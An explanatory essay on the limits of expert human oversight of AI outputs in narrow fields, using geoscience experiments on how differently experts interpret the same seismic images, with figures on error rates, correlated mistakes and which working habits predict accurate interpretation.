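# Overseeing AI in fields where only a few experts can judge the output

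## Why some AI outputs can be checked by only a few people

People oversee an AI system by judging its outputs in order to train it, score it or decide whether to rely on it. Almost anyone can do this for many outputs. Most adults, for example, can tell whether a program has found the bus in a photograph. Other outputs belong to narrow fields. If a model maps broken rock layers three kilometres under the North Sea, only someone trained to read such maps can tell whether the result is any good. Few people have that training, and they often disagree with one another. Geoscientists have been measuring this disagreement for about two decades by giving many experts the same data and comparing what they draw. In some experiments the organisers knew the true answer, so they could count errors as well as differences.

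Human judgement enters an AI system at three points. During training, people supply examples of good answers or say which of two answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model until its outputs match. During evaluation, people supply the answers against which developers score the model. Before use, a person may review an output and decide whether to act on it. An answer used for training or scoring is called a reference label, even if it is wrong. An expert's mistake does different damage at each point. In training, the model learns the mistake. In evaluation, the model scores higher for repeating the mistake than for answering correctly. In review, the expert approves outputs that repeat the mistake and rejects correct ones.

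In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues examine the role of human judgement in AI, from curating data to auditing systems and overseeing them in use. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that shifts with context, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and "expertise-limited verification". The last means that checkers are limited by what they know, so more time doesn't help if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

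On a page about research problems, UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people judge outputs that are too hard or too many for them to check unaided. The idea is to turn a hard question into easier ones that people can answer reliably, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant or by having two models argue against each other.

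### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how well people can judge the results. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but its definitions apply more widely. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, meaning that someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on what is correct. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it has gone well. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Naming the objects in a photograph is also fuzzy, because it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus, although people recognise one easily.

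Fuzzy tasks can therefore be easy to judge. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is "systematically flawed". If judges erred at random, a developer could collect more judgements and let the errors cancel, but this does not work when the errors all lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. They were able to correct the mistake because they could test their hypotheses. This kind of correction works less well where tests are harder to carry out, as in psychology. The same is true in parts of geology, where a wrong map of rock four kilometres down may go uncorrected until somebody pays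 to drill.

Some tasks are hard to supervise only for outsiders. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using these tasks for research on oversight, because non-specialists can try out different methods and check the results against a specialist's verdict. That works only if the specialist is right, and specialists can misread a seismic image, which is a picture of underground layers made from reflected sound. In *What do you think this is?*, Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) gave 412 geoscientists a seismic image whose correct interpretation was already known. The most common interpretation was wrong, so a specialist's verdict on that image could not reliably stand in for the truth.

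### Four separate difficulties

Suppose a company hires specialists to check a model that marks faults, which are fractures where rock layers have slipped past each other. The company finds the checking slow and unreliable. Four things could be wrong, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A field may have so few specialists that they don't have time to review every output. They may judge the outputs they do review perfectly well, but the company has to decide which ones they should review.

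Specialists may disagree. *Sage Hen Flat pluton, California, and Increasing Trust by Communicating Uncertainty* (Shipley, Tikoff and Nelson, 2025) discusses a pluton, a body of rock that solidified from magma underground. Two teams' geological maps of the area contradict each other about the pluton's shape below the surface. A developer who took labels from only one team would get a consistent set with no sign of the other interpretation.

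Even experts may be unable to establish the right answer. In geology, most rock lies too deep for anyone to examine directly, and natural processes have permanently destroyed some of the evidence, as *Explicit Instruction of Scientific Uncertainty* points out about the geosciences in general. In *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, Macrae, Bond and colleagues (2016) asked five leading experts to separately interpret a real seismic image from the North Sea, for which the researchers had no correct answer. All five interpretations differed, yet each fitted the data and broke no accepted geological rule, so a sixth expert might only have added another opinion without settling which was true.

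Specialists may also tend to make the same mistakes. These correlated errors undo the benefit of asking more people. If five judges each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five learned from the same textbook and go wrong on the same cases, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than any one of them. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in AI research, where ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may look like strong evidence together, even though all ten rest on one doubtful assumption.

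Shared error is also why we need to distinguish agreement from accuracy. Agreement is how often two judges give the same answer, and accuracy is how often an answer is true. Suppose two specialists who have spent their careers in heavily faulted country look at ten seismic images, each with a break in the layers, and call all ten breaks faults. If only two are faults and the other eight are edges of buried river channels, the specialists' agreement is 100% and their accuracy is 20%. A model trained on their labels could match them perfectly and be wrong on eight images out of ten.

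Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. When two judges differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so if they differ on 30% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Judges who always agree could have any level of accuracy, because they could be making the same errors.

### How a seismic image is made

Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Seismic Reflection Profiling Tutorial* describes how seismic profiling is done at sea. An air gun on a ship releases a pulse of sound, which travels through the water into the sediment and rock below. At each boundary between layers, some of the sound bounces back and the rest continues down. A hydrophone, an underwater microphone towed behind the ship, records the echoes for several seconds. The crew plots each recording as a thin vertical stripe, darkest where the sound was most intense. After 30 to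 60 seconds, they fire again from a little further along and plot the next stripe to the right of the last. Over several hours, the stripes build up a picture that looks like a slice through the earth.

The resemblance is imperfect. Only the boundaries reflect sound, so a layer appears as a top and a bottom with nothing between. The vertical scale is the time the echo took, and turning time into thickness requires the speed of sound in the rock. If a layer is T seconds thick on the image and sound crosses it at speed V, its true thickness is

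H = VT/2

where the 2 arises because the sound passes through the layer twice, going down and coming back. Sound travels at 2 to 4 kilometres per second in sediment and 3 to 8 in rock. A band one second thick on the image could therefore be 1.5 kilometres of rock at the slow end or 4 kilometres at the fast end, and a wrong guess about speed distorts the shapes.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Seismic Reflection* lists further limits. Layers thinner than half the wavelength of the sound do not show up separately, and a gradual change from one rock to another may give no echo at all. Tilted layers appear shallower than they are. Layers cut by a fault produce curved false echoes at their broken ends, which processing can correct. True echoes are weak late in the recording, and noise or sound that has bounced more than once can hide them. The people who run the survey and process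 the data also affect the image. Clare Bond, a structural geologist at the University of Aberdeen, points out in the CSEG Recorder's *Recognize conceptual uncertainty and bias* that they may choose a type of survey with a certain depth and style of structure in mind. Their processing settings then affect which features stand out, so some possible interpretations have become less likely before any interpreter sees the image.

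A horizon, the boundary of a rock layer, usually appears on the finished image as a band that an interpreter can follow sideways with a pen. Faults are harder to trace because a fault surface rarely reflects sound itself. *Impact of seismic image quality on fault interpretation uncertainty* (Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains that interpreters instead look for places where the bands stop, and join those points into a line. But bands can also stop because of noise, processing, an old channel, a change in the kind of sediment, or an unconformity, which is a surface where erosion removed rock before new layers settled on top. Alcalde and colleagues complain that remarkably few publications or training materials explain how to interpret faults, and that the materials make the job seem routine, with little uncertainty.

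### Several histories, one image

An interpreter who has drawn every line in the right place still has to work out how the rocks came to be that way, because the image shows only the end state. Bond and colleagues built their 2007 image from a model in which the crust first stretched, so that rock slid down along a fault, and was later compressed, so that rock moved back up the same fault. Geologists call this sequence inversion. Before the experiment, the team sketched other histories that would fit the same picture, including a fold growing over an advancing fault, sideways slip, and salt pushing up from below. Sideways slip can fit because a vertical slice does not show rock moving towards or away from the viewer.

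Bond and colleagues use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for the range of geological ideas that experts could apply to one data set. This differs from measurement error. *Uncertainty in Structural Interpretation* (Bond, 2015) separates the position of an echo, to which a geologist can attach an error bar, from where a fault runs or whether it exists at all. The traditional remedy, which goes back to the geologist T. C. Chamberlin in the 1890s, is to consider several hypotheses at once and discard them as new data come in. Bond reports that geologists rarely do this and usually commit early to a single model.

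Three biases help to explain that attachment. Availability bias means favouring the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, as when a geologist who has just spent six months working on compressed mountain belts sees another one. Anchoring bias means failing to move away from a first idea or an accepted view, such as the expectation of salt structures in any image from the Gulf of Mexico. Confirmation bias means seeking out evidence for what one already believes and ignoring the rest. These biases affect human judgement in general, and *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) warns that anchoring and related biases distort the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems.

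### When someone knows the answer

The geological record is useful because researchers can sometimes find out who was right. One method is to invent a piece of geology, calculate the echoes it would produce, and show experts only the resulting synthetic image. Whoever invented the geology knows the answer with certainty. Another method uses boreholes, which show which layers lie at which depth. Organisers can hold back the results and compare them with what experts predicted. A borehole gives the answer for real rock, but only along its own narrow line. Most of the oversight experiments that Bowkis and colleagues would like to see need a similar task with a known answer, to stand in for a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

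Researchers also need a known answer to compare how accurately people interpret different kinds of data. In *Structural model creation*, Bond, Johnson and Ellis gave a new group of geologists eleven synthetic boreholes through the model behind the 2007 seismic image, instead of the image itself. Of this group, 69% recognised inversion, compared with fewer than a quarter of the people who had seen the image. The size of the gap deserves some caution because the borehole group had only 19 members, mainly from mining, and their sheets already identified the faults.

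These studies have an obvious weakness as evidence about AI oversight, because most tested people interpreting data and very few tested people checking an AI. A reviewer starts with a finished interpretation, which might make its errors easier to notice or might make it easier to accept. Experiments in which everyone starts from a bare image cannot show which. The conditions also differed from ordinary work. The 412 geoscientists, who took part in 2005 and 2006, had one printed image, with no location, no neighbouring data and no way to test their ideas, and many asked where in the world it came from. A working interpreter would normally know the location, which might improve the interpretation or might bias it. The numerical error rates therefore do not apply to a specialist who labels images with a full survey available, and still less to one who reviews a model's output.

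## How differently experts read the same geological data

*That's why it's called interpretation*, a 2003 paper by E. C. Rankey and J. C. Mitchell, reports what Bond calls the first experiment on how several geologists interpret the same data set. Rankey and Mitchell gave six geoscientists seismic and well data from a carbonate reef system, which is limestone built up by living things. The interpretations differed, particularly on how much of the rock was good enough to hold oil or gas. Partway through, Rankey and Mitchell handed out more data and saw signs that the geoscientists were anchored to their first ideas. They concluded that interpretations probably rest on earlier experience and preconceived notions. The experiment shows that experts differ, but six people are too few to show how common each answer is.

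Bond and colleagues wanted to find the full range of interpretations people would give of their 2007 image. They printed it in colour on A4 paper with a questionnaire on the back, and took it to conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. Each participant drew one interpretation and answered questions about education, years of experience, main field and ability. Not all 412 participants were experts in a strong sense. According to a breakdown that Bond and colleagues published with their later borehole study, 33% had more than 15 years of experience, 27% were students, and only 27% called themselves specialists in structural geology, the study of how rocks deform.

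### One image, 412 answers

The team sorted the answers by tectonic setting, the kind of movement that the participant thought had shaped the rocks. To keep their own preferences out of the sorting, they accepted only firm evidence: layers drawn as offset across a fault, arrows or labels showing which way the rock moved, or a written note. If an answer mixed several settings, they counted the dominant one.

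| Setting | What it means | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust | compression pushed rock up and over other rock | 26% |
| Inversion (the true answer) | stretching, then compression | 21% |
| Salt or mud | soft material rose from below | 8% |
| Extension | stretching only | 6% |
| Other | for example, a buried reef | 5% |
| Strike-slip | rock slid sideways | 2% |
| Unclear | the team could not identify a setting | 32% |

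Only about 10% of participants drew the history as the team had built it, with stretching and compression on the same fault. The rest of the inversion group put the two movements in different places, such as on separate faults.

Bond and colleagues conclude that 79% of participants applied the wrong concept. That figure combines the 47% whose answers definitely showed a setting other than inversion, the correct one, with the 32% whose concept the team could not identify. Some of the 32% may have had inversion in mind, so the share who had the right idea lies between 21% and 53%. Among the answers that the team could classify, 31% showed inversion and 38% showed thrusting. The strike-slip figure is probably too low, because no participant marked movement towards or away from the viewer, even those who wrote that the rocks had slid sideways.

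Participants looked at much the same parts of the image. The two main segments of the fault stood out as strong echoes, and 69% and 68% of participants highlighted them. The next most popular feature, highlighted by 62%, was a patch with almost no data, which in the model is a small side branch of the fault. Many participants labelled it as rising salt or mud, or as a gas chimney, a zone where gas seeping upwards has blurred the echoes. An oil company might treat such a label as a sign of oil or gas, so the mistake could be expensive. Only 23% marked all three main strands of the fault.

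### Speciality, experience and effort

Across the whole group, specialising in a feature such as thrusts or salt had only a small effect on whether participants found that feature in the data. Some participants did draw what they were used to seeing. A doctoral student who worked on salt drew a dome pushed up by salt, and a master's student who studied the layering of sediments drew a reef. The table compares people who named one main speciality with everyone else, using group sizes estimated from the published percentages.

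| Main speciality | Approximate number of people | Specialists who gave that answer | Others who gave that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | 53 | 29% | 27% |
| Inversion | 8 | 25% | 20% |
| Extension | 74 | 10% | 3% |
| Salt or mud | 16 | 13% | 7% |
| Strike-slip | 49 | 0% | 3% |

Bond and colleagues note that not all of these differences are statistically significant. The small groups explain this, since the 25% for inversion specialists is about two people out of eight, and the 13% for salt is also about two people. The team also asked only for a main speciality, so they could not distinguish geologists who knew one setting from those who knew several. They contrast their result with Rankey and Mitchell's conclusion about preconceived notions, and suggest that training and working methods may matter more than speciality.

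Length of experience made no visible difference. 76% of students gave a wrong answer, as did 76% of people with 15 or more years of experience. The categories were loose, since someone two years into a doctorate could have ticked "student" or counted the two years as professional experience, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for people who had been working for 15 years. Years in the job would have been a poor guide for anyone hiring checkers to interpret this image.

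The number of techniques a participant used was a better guide to whether they recognised inversion. The team counted five techniques: drawing along features such as faults, tracing horizons, drawing straight "sticks", adding notes and arrows, and writing a description or sketching how the rocks had changed over time. Of the 176 people who used one technique, 13% recognised inversion, compared with 25% of the 202 who used two and 52% of the 31 who used three. Both people who used four recognised it. Bond and colleagues think the count reflects how hard each person questioned the data.

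The rise may also reflect how the team scored the drawings, since they could credit inversion only to people who had left evidence of it on the paper. If two geologists both thought of inversion, but one drew only the faults while the other also added arrows and a sketch, the team would have classed the first drawing as unclear and the second as correct. Some of the advantage may therefore come from showing more of one's thinking. Later studies looked more closely at which habits go with good interpretation.

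### How fair was the test?

Participants lacked a location and other data, and they could give only one answer. A geologist would normally test a first idea by collecting more data or by restoring the section, which means undoing the rock movements on paper to see whether the layers fit back together. The results therefore describe first answers, and a team with months to work on a survey might well do better.

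Many participants wanted to know where the image came from, and guessed. At a meeting of the Geological Society of London's Tectonic Studies Group in 2006, organisers put the image on a poster next to a map of the world. People interpreted the image, then stuck a numbered dot on the map where they thought it came from. Bond reports that the dots were spread all over the globe, with some clusters that may have formed because people could see where others had put theirs.

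A more basic objection is that several answers may have been reasonable, and Bond and colleagues agree that more than one was geologically sound. On that view, a "wrong" answer is one that didn't match the model, and the expert who gave it may still have reasoned well.

Bond later described a check that would have pointed to inversion. An interpreter could bend the sheet round until its left and right edges met, then match the bands on either side of the disturbed zone. This shows each layer's level before the rocks moved, which geologists call its regional. Stretching leaves a layer below its regional, and compression lifts it above. The 2007 image has layers below their regional in some places and above it in others, so Bond argues that the structure must have inverted. If Bond is right, interpreters who showed only thrusting missed available evidence. This is hard to reconcile fully with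 the earlier statement that several solutions were sound. Which view is correct affects how many answers count as errors, but not how much the answers differed.

The image may also have favoured thrusting. Bond and colleagues suggest this because thrusting was the most popular answer, but a common mistake would produce the same pattern. *TS Must-Read*, a blog series from the European Geosciences Union's tectonics division, gives an independent reason. The most recent movement is usually the easiest to see in geological data, and in this model compression came last, which helps explain the thrust answers. This also suggests that the same mistake would occur outside the experiment, because the latest movement is usually the easiest to see in real rocks with a long history too. Adding interpreters would then add more thrust answers, so a simple vote would not correct the mistake.

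### Disagreement about position and about concept

Two participants at a petroleum conference, each with more than 15 years of experience, marked the same features near the top of the 2007 image as faults, although the model has no faults there. The one who specialised in compression drew them as thrusts, along which rock had been pushed up, and the one who specialised in extension drew them as faults along which rock had slid down.

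This example contains two kinds of disagreement that are easy to confuse. People disagree about position when they accept that a feature exists but place it differently. They disagree about concept when they differ on whether the feature exists, what it is or how it formed. A program that compared only the two professionals' lines would score them as agreeing, although their accounts of the rock contradict each other.

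Averaging can help with position. If five interpreters place a fault 100, 150, 180, 220 and 250 metres from a well, the average of 180 metres is a sensible estimate, and the spread gives some idea of the doubt. But if three interpreters think the rock on one side dropped by 100 metres and two think it rose by 100 metres, the average is a drop of 20 metres, which none of them believes. Bond raises a similar problem with maps that use colour to show uncertainty, because a single blended value cannot show that a surface may lie in either of two places but certainly not halfway between them.

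Interpreters who place faults in almost the same positions can also disagree widely about the geological concept. Two faults may run towards each other and seem to meet, but the rock at the meeting point may have moved too little for the shift to show up on a seismic image. One interpreter could join the faults and another could leave a small gap. Their maps would look almost the same but differ on whether oil or water can pass between the rocks on either side. Bond and colleagues argue that the choice of concept can matter more than the exact placing of faults and horizons, because the interpreter builds the rest of the geological model on it.

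### Seventy-eight interpretations of a North Sea oil field

The 2007 image was a single slice. Oil companies now mostly work with three-dimensional surveys, which might be expected to remove much of the disagreement because an interpreter can follow a fault from one closely spaced slice to the next instead of guessing across wide gaps. In *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation*, Schaaf and Bond (2019) examined how 78 final-year undergraduates at the University of Aberdeen had interpreted a survey of Gullfaks, an oil field in the northern North Sea. The students used seismic data, 14 wells and standard industry software to trace horizons and then the major faults. Schaaf and Bond excluded 12 other projects that were incomplete or had corrupted files.

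They concentrated on three faults in the western part of the field, where the structure is fairly simple, with blocks of rock tilted like a row of falling dominoes. The kind of movement was therefore much less uncertain than in the 2007 experiment. Even so, the students produced 11 different fault networks, meaning different accounts of which faults exist and which ones join. Most students drew one of five networks, and no more than three drew any single one of the other six. Most of the variation came from one fault that appears to split in two towards the south. Students differed on whether to draw both branches and on which branch ended against the other.

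Schaaf and Bond compared the students' fault networks with one that the geologists Fossen and Hesthammer had published in 1998. The students' most common network differed from the published one, which corresponded to either their second or their fourth most common. The difference matters because the network determines how many separate blocks the faults cut the rock into, and so how oil or groundwater can move through it.

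The students also placed the same faults in different positions. Schaaf and Bond measured the west-to-east spread as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average position. The spread was 791 metres for Fault 1, 384 for Fault 2 and 575 for Fault 3, and it grew steadily with depth. Estimates of throw, the vertical distance a fault has shifted the layers, varied too. At one point along Fault 1, the median estimate was about 180 metres, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 144 metres.

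The students disagreed more about the position of Fault 3 where the image was less clear. In the north, strong echoes lie on both sides of the fault, and most students placed it in the narrow gap between them. Further south, the echoes on the eastern side fade, and the standard deviation rises by 64%. Where noise covers both sides, it rises by 289%, and the students' lines are scattered almost evenly across the area. The students all worked on the same survey, so a difference in ability between two groups cannot explain the change. Effort might explain part of it. Schaaf and Bond found that wells made the students agree more closely on a horizon in the clear western part, but not in the noisy east, and suggest that students short of time concentrated on the west.

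Some of the spread in position came from students confusing one fault with another. At the northern end, the lines for Fault 3 form two clusters because some students placed it further east, where there is another fault. Calculating a single standard deviation for all the lines would mix these misidentifications with imprecision in measurement.

Where the image was poor, students seem to have extended faults from clearer areas nearby and kept to the shapes that faults usually have, avoiding sudden bends. This is sensible geology, but it means that people can agree in a noisy area because they learned the same rules, even though the echoes there give little support to any of their lines.

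Schaaf and Bond expect students to fall at the upper end of the range of uncertainty, so these distances should not serve as estimates of how far apart trained specialists would be. But the students had taken the same course with the same software and instructions, which may have made their ideas more alike than those of specialists from different companies. The experiment also cannot show who was right, because Fossen and Hesthammer's network is itself an expert interpretation of the field. Schaaf and Bond criticise the published use of one average direction for each fault, because the faults curve.

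The student data are more useful for comparing one part of a survey with another, as in the case of Fault 3. They also suggest that a large group of beginners can be useful collectively. When Schaaf and Bond pooled the students' estimates, throw varied along the faults in a pattern similar to that on the published maps. But inexperience alone doesn't explain such disagreement. The five leading experts who gave Macrae and colleagues five different interpretations had a median of 24.5 years of experience since their highest degree.

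### How image quality changes agreement

At Gullfaks, the clear and noisy areas contained different rock, so the geology itself may have been harder in some places. Alcalde and colleagues kept the rock the same and changed the picture. They took a 31-kilometre seismic image from the Gulf of Suez and made two versions. One kept the usual vertical scale in time. For the other, they converted time into depth with a simple formula in which sound travels faster the deeper it goes:

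Z = V₀(e^(kt) − 1)/k

Here Z is the depth in metres, t is the sound's one-way travel time in seconds, V₀ is the speed of sound at the top (1,500 metres per second) and k is the rate at which that speed increases (0.5). The deepest echoes took six seconds to go down and back, so t is 3 and Z is about 10.5 kilometres.

The team converted the finished picture from time to depth, which stretched it and made it fainter. The time version had almost three times as much contrast between light and dark, and the bands in the depth version were on average 63% less continuous. Seventy people interpreted the time version and 126 interpreted the depth version, with up to 30 minutes each. They ranged from inexperienced students to specialists with more than 30 years in the field. The team told them to draw the major fault, so nearly all the disagreement the team measured was about the fault's position and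 extent.

The team compared the two groups by measuring the width of the zone that held the middle half of the fault lines at each depth. The widths were similar down to 3.5 kilometres. Below that, the zone widened faster on the fainter picture, and at the bottom it was twice as wide as on the clearer one. The outermost lines were about 15 kilometres apart at the bottom of both pictures. Because the groups differed in size, the team also drew a random sample of 70 people from the larger group and got similar results.

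Participants drew the fault deeper on the faint version, even though they could see less. On average, they took it down to 6.6 kilometres, compared with 4.7 on the clear version. Alcalde and colleagues think strong bands discourage people from drawing a fault through them, so people have one less reason to stop when the image is faint. The direction of the fault lines also varied more on the faint version. Below 5 kilometres, 23 of its 211 fault lines sloped to the right, compared with 5 of 116 on the clear version.

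The depth version was also 18% taller, which may have changed how steep the fault looked. Alcalde and colleagues acknowledge this but think image quality had the larger effect, because the lines spread out most where contrast and continuity were lowest. They suggest that below a certain quality, the data hardly constrain an interpreter.

Both versions came from the same echoes, so people with the clearer picture had no additional evidence about the rock, yet they agreed more closely. Alcalde and colleagues warn that processing can therefore make a fault's position look more certain than the original data justify. Processing often strengthens the bands on the assumption that layers are nearly flat and unbroken. If that assumption is false, interpreters could agree on a fault position that comes more from the processing than from the rock. The experiment cannot show how often this happens,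 since nobody knew exactly where the Gulf of Suez fault ran.

### Boreholes and outcrops

Geologists also disagree when they have no seismic image to interpret. In the borehole experiment by Bond and colleagues, most of the 19 participants recognised inversion, but five (26%) drew thrusts, the same share as chose thrusting from the seismic image. The borehole group did better mainly because fewer people gave unclear or unusual answers. With so few participants, the exact match in thrusting could be chance.

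The participants' lines overlapped most where boreholes were close together. Across the wide gap on the right of the section, they overlapped for only one horizon, which also appeared at the surface. Nobody interpreted the borehole at the far right, although it would have helped to confirm the original level of the layers.

Bond and colleagues suggest that boreholes make people reason more. Someone with a seismic image can follow a band across the page without asking whether the whole structure makes sense, whereas someone with boreholes has to decide whether a layer in one hole connects to a layer in the next, and each decision tests their overall idea. The borehole group's background may also have helped. In that group, 26% named areas with several episodes of deformation as their main field, while only 2% of the seismic group named inversion. The experiment therefore cannot separate the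 effect of the data from the effect of the participants' backgrounds.

Geologists can misread rock they see directly. Bond describes work from 1975 by Chadwick, who found that geologists saw more folds that arch upwards than sag downwards. They also tended to remember the fan-shaped patterns of cleavage (the closely spaced planes along which folded rock splits) as textbooks draw them rather than as they were.

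## What makes one specialist's judgement more reliable than another's

An overseer with a small budget may have to choose only two or three specialists to pay. Length of experience didn't predict accuracy in the 2007 experiment, where students were wrong as often as people with 15 or more years in the field. Later studies recorded people's backgrounds in more detail and also looked at how they worked.

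Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012), in *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, gave 184 experts from universities and industry a synthetic seismic image to interpret. Just over a third interpreted it correctly. Those with a master's degree or a doctorate did better, regardless of how many years they had worked. Only 18 checked whether the shapes they had drawn were geometrically possible and whether the rocks could have moved into them over time. These 18 were almost three times more likely to be right than the others.

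Both findings are correlations, because the experts chose whether to take a further degree and whether to check their work. Those who checked may have been careful geologists who would have done well anyway. Bond and colleagues controlled for several recorded factors at once, but they could not control for carefulness if nobody measured it. They still recommend that employers hire more people with postgraduate degrees and make such checks part of normal procedure.

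### A survey of 444 geoscientists

*Uncertainty in geoscience interpretation*, Macrae's 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, draws on more than 700 geoscientists' interpretations of the real North Sea image introduced earlier. The 2016 paper by Macrae and colleagues covers 444 who counted as experienced, meaning that they had a degree, more than two years of work since their highest qualification, and some experience of both seismic interpretation and structural geology.

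Nobody knew the correct answer for this image, so the team scored people against leading experts. The thesis used six of these experts and the 2016 paper used five. Each expert spent at least half an hour on the image and then listed the six to nine features that mattered most to their interpretation. Macrae compared every drawing with these lists by eye, and two colleagues checked a sample. A participant's score was the most features their drawing shared with any one expert's list. The median score was three, and the highest was eight.

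The team then looked for backgrounds and techniques that were associated with high scores. They report odds ratios, which are easier to read as probabilities. Suppose a geologist without a given advantage has a 50% chance of reaching some score. The last column of the table shows the chance for an otherwise identical geologist with that advantage.

| Background or technique | Odds ratio | Chance, if otherwise 50% |
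|---|---|---|
| Wrote about geological time, such as whether a layer formed before or during faulting | 4.46 | 82% |
| Drew a cartoon to explain part of the interpretation | 3.76 | 79% |
| Specialist in structural geology, compared with basic knowledge | 3.25 | 76% |
| Wrote about geological processes | 2.70 | 73% |
| Named the tectonic concept | 2.34 | 70% |
| Used seismic images daily or weekly, compared with yearly or never | 2.33 | 70% |
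| Drew arrows showing movement on faults | 1.83 | 65% |
| Worked mainly for a major oil company | 1.81 | 64% |
| Each additional part of the world worked in | 1.04 | 51% |

Time spent on the image made no significant difference. Macrae and colleagues conclude that techniques generally matter more than background, although the margins of error are wide. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 8 for writing about time and from 1.8 to 5.9 for specialising in structural geology, so the order of these two in the table is uncertain.

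The thesis also found that experience influenced scores more than education did, which seems to conflict with the 2012 result about degrees. But one study scored people against the truth and the other against experts, and the two may also have defined experience differently. In the 2012 study, years of work did not explain the benefit of a degree, while in the 2016 paper, knowledge of structural geology and frequent work with seismic images stood out. An overseer would therefore learn more by asking candidates what work they do each week than by asking how long they have been in the field.

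### Why long practice may not produce good judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. Experts can develop this skill only if their surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and they get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn what the cues mean.

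Some nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies recognised dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They could learn to do this because infections produce early signs and the tests later showed whether their suspicions were right. A stock trader has less to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

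Subsurface interpretation partly meets the condition of regular surroundings. Sound reflects according to fixed physical laws, and layers separated by a fault must fit back together. The image also doesn't change while the interpreter studies it. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, linked unchanging material to good expert performance and listed soil judges and photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise. But several geological histories can produce the same seismic image, and a poor image may contain few reliable cues.

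Slow and incomplete feedback is a more serious problem. An interpreter may wait years for a borehole to test an interpretation, and companies never drill most of the rock in a survey. They drill mainly where an interpretation looks promising, so interpreters seldom find out about structures they wrongly dismissed. Even a borehole may not show how the layers got there. Colleagues respond much sooner, but an interpreter mainly learns from their agreement what they think.

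Kahneman and Klein also argue that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An interpreter could likewise become very accurate at tracing layers between closely spaced wells but have had little chance to learn whether their accounts of past movements are correct. This may be why years of experience made no difference in 2007, when the task was to recognise a history of movements.

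An overseer also cannot rely on how sure a specialist feels. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. A specialist with a neat explanation of a blurred image may therefore feel more certain than they should.

### What happened when interpreters had to explain the history

The survey could not show whether writing about geological time improves an interpretation or whether good interpreters simply tend to do it. Macrae and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 49 experienced geoscientists from four oil and gas companies, none of whom had taken part in the survey. Managers who did not know the hypothesis randomly split them into two groups of roughly equal experience. Everyone had 35 minutes with the North Sea image. The 24 people in the control group were told to interpret the whole image,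 as in the survey. The other 25 were also asked to focus on how the geology had evolved and to summarise this in writing.

The group with the extra instruction scored 4.12 on average, 62% higher than the control group's 2.54. If the instruction had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand trials. The higher-scoring group happened to have less experience, with a median of 14 years against 20.5, and it finished sooner, in a median of 22.5 minutes against 30.

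In the control group, 83% of the geologists said afterwards that they had considered how the geology evolved, but only one had done so by the team's definition, which required evidence on the page. Specialists will probably tell an overseer that they think about geological history, whether or not their work shows it.

Macrae and colleagues attribute the improvement to the act of writing. The instruction asked people both to think about evolution and to write about it, so the trial supports the slightly broader claim that doing the two together helped. Only 14 of the 25 wrote an account. They averaged 4.71 and the other 11 averaged 3.36, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 14 had chosen to write. As in 2007, the scoring may also have favoured people who put more of their thinking on the page. Macrae scored the drawings, and the paper describes no attempt to hide which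 group they came from, which would have been difficult because some sheets carried the requested summary. The trial also used only one image.

Checks of this kind are uncommon in ordinary work. In the CSEG Recorder's *Interview with Clare Bond*, Bond says that companies use software to undo or simulate the rock movements only in special cases, when someone has already identified uncertainty in the structure. For general use, she suggests a simpler check, drawing a pen-and-paper cartoon of how the geology changed through time.

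### The problem of scoring experts against experts

The scores in the survey and the trial measure how closely a person resembles a leading expert, so making any mistake that the leading experts share raises a person's score. A high score could therefore reflect conventional training more than accuracy.

Scoring each participant against the closest match among five experts reduces this problem. Four of the five thought that stretching had shaped the rocks, but a participant who sided with the fifth could still score well. Someone who was right in a way that none of the five had considered would score badly. Macrae and colleagues report that the experts had at least partly covered every geologically valid interpretation the team found. However, the team judged validity by accepted geological rules, which the experts had also followed.

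Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study expert intuition usually identify experts by their peers' opinions. They accept this where there is also evidence that those opinions reflect real success. Firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, and the damage is some evidence for their judgement. Reputations in seismic interpretation have less evidence behind them when nobody drills to find out who was right.

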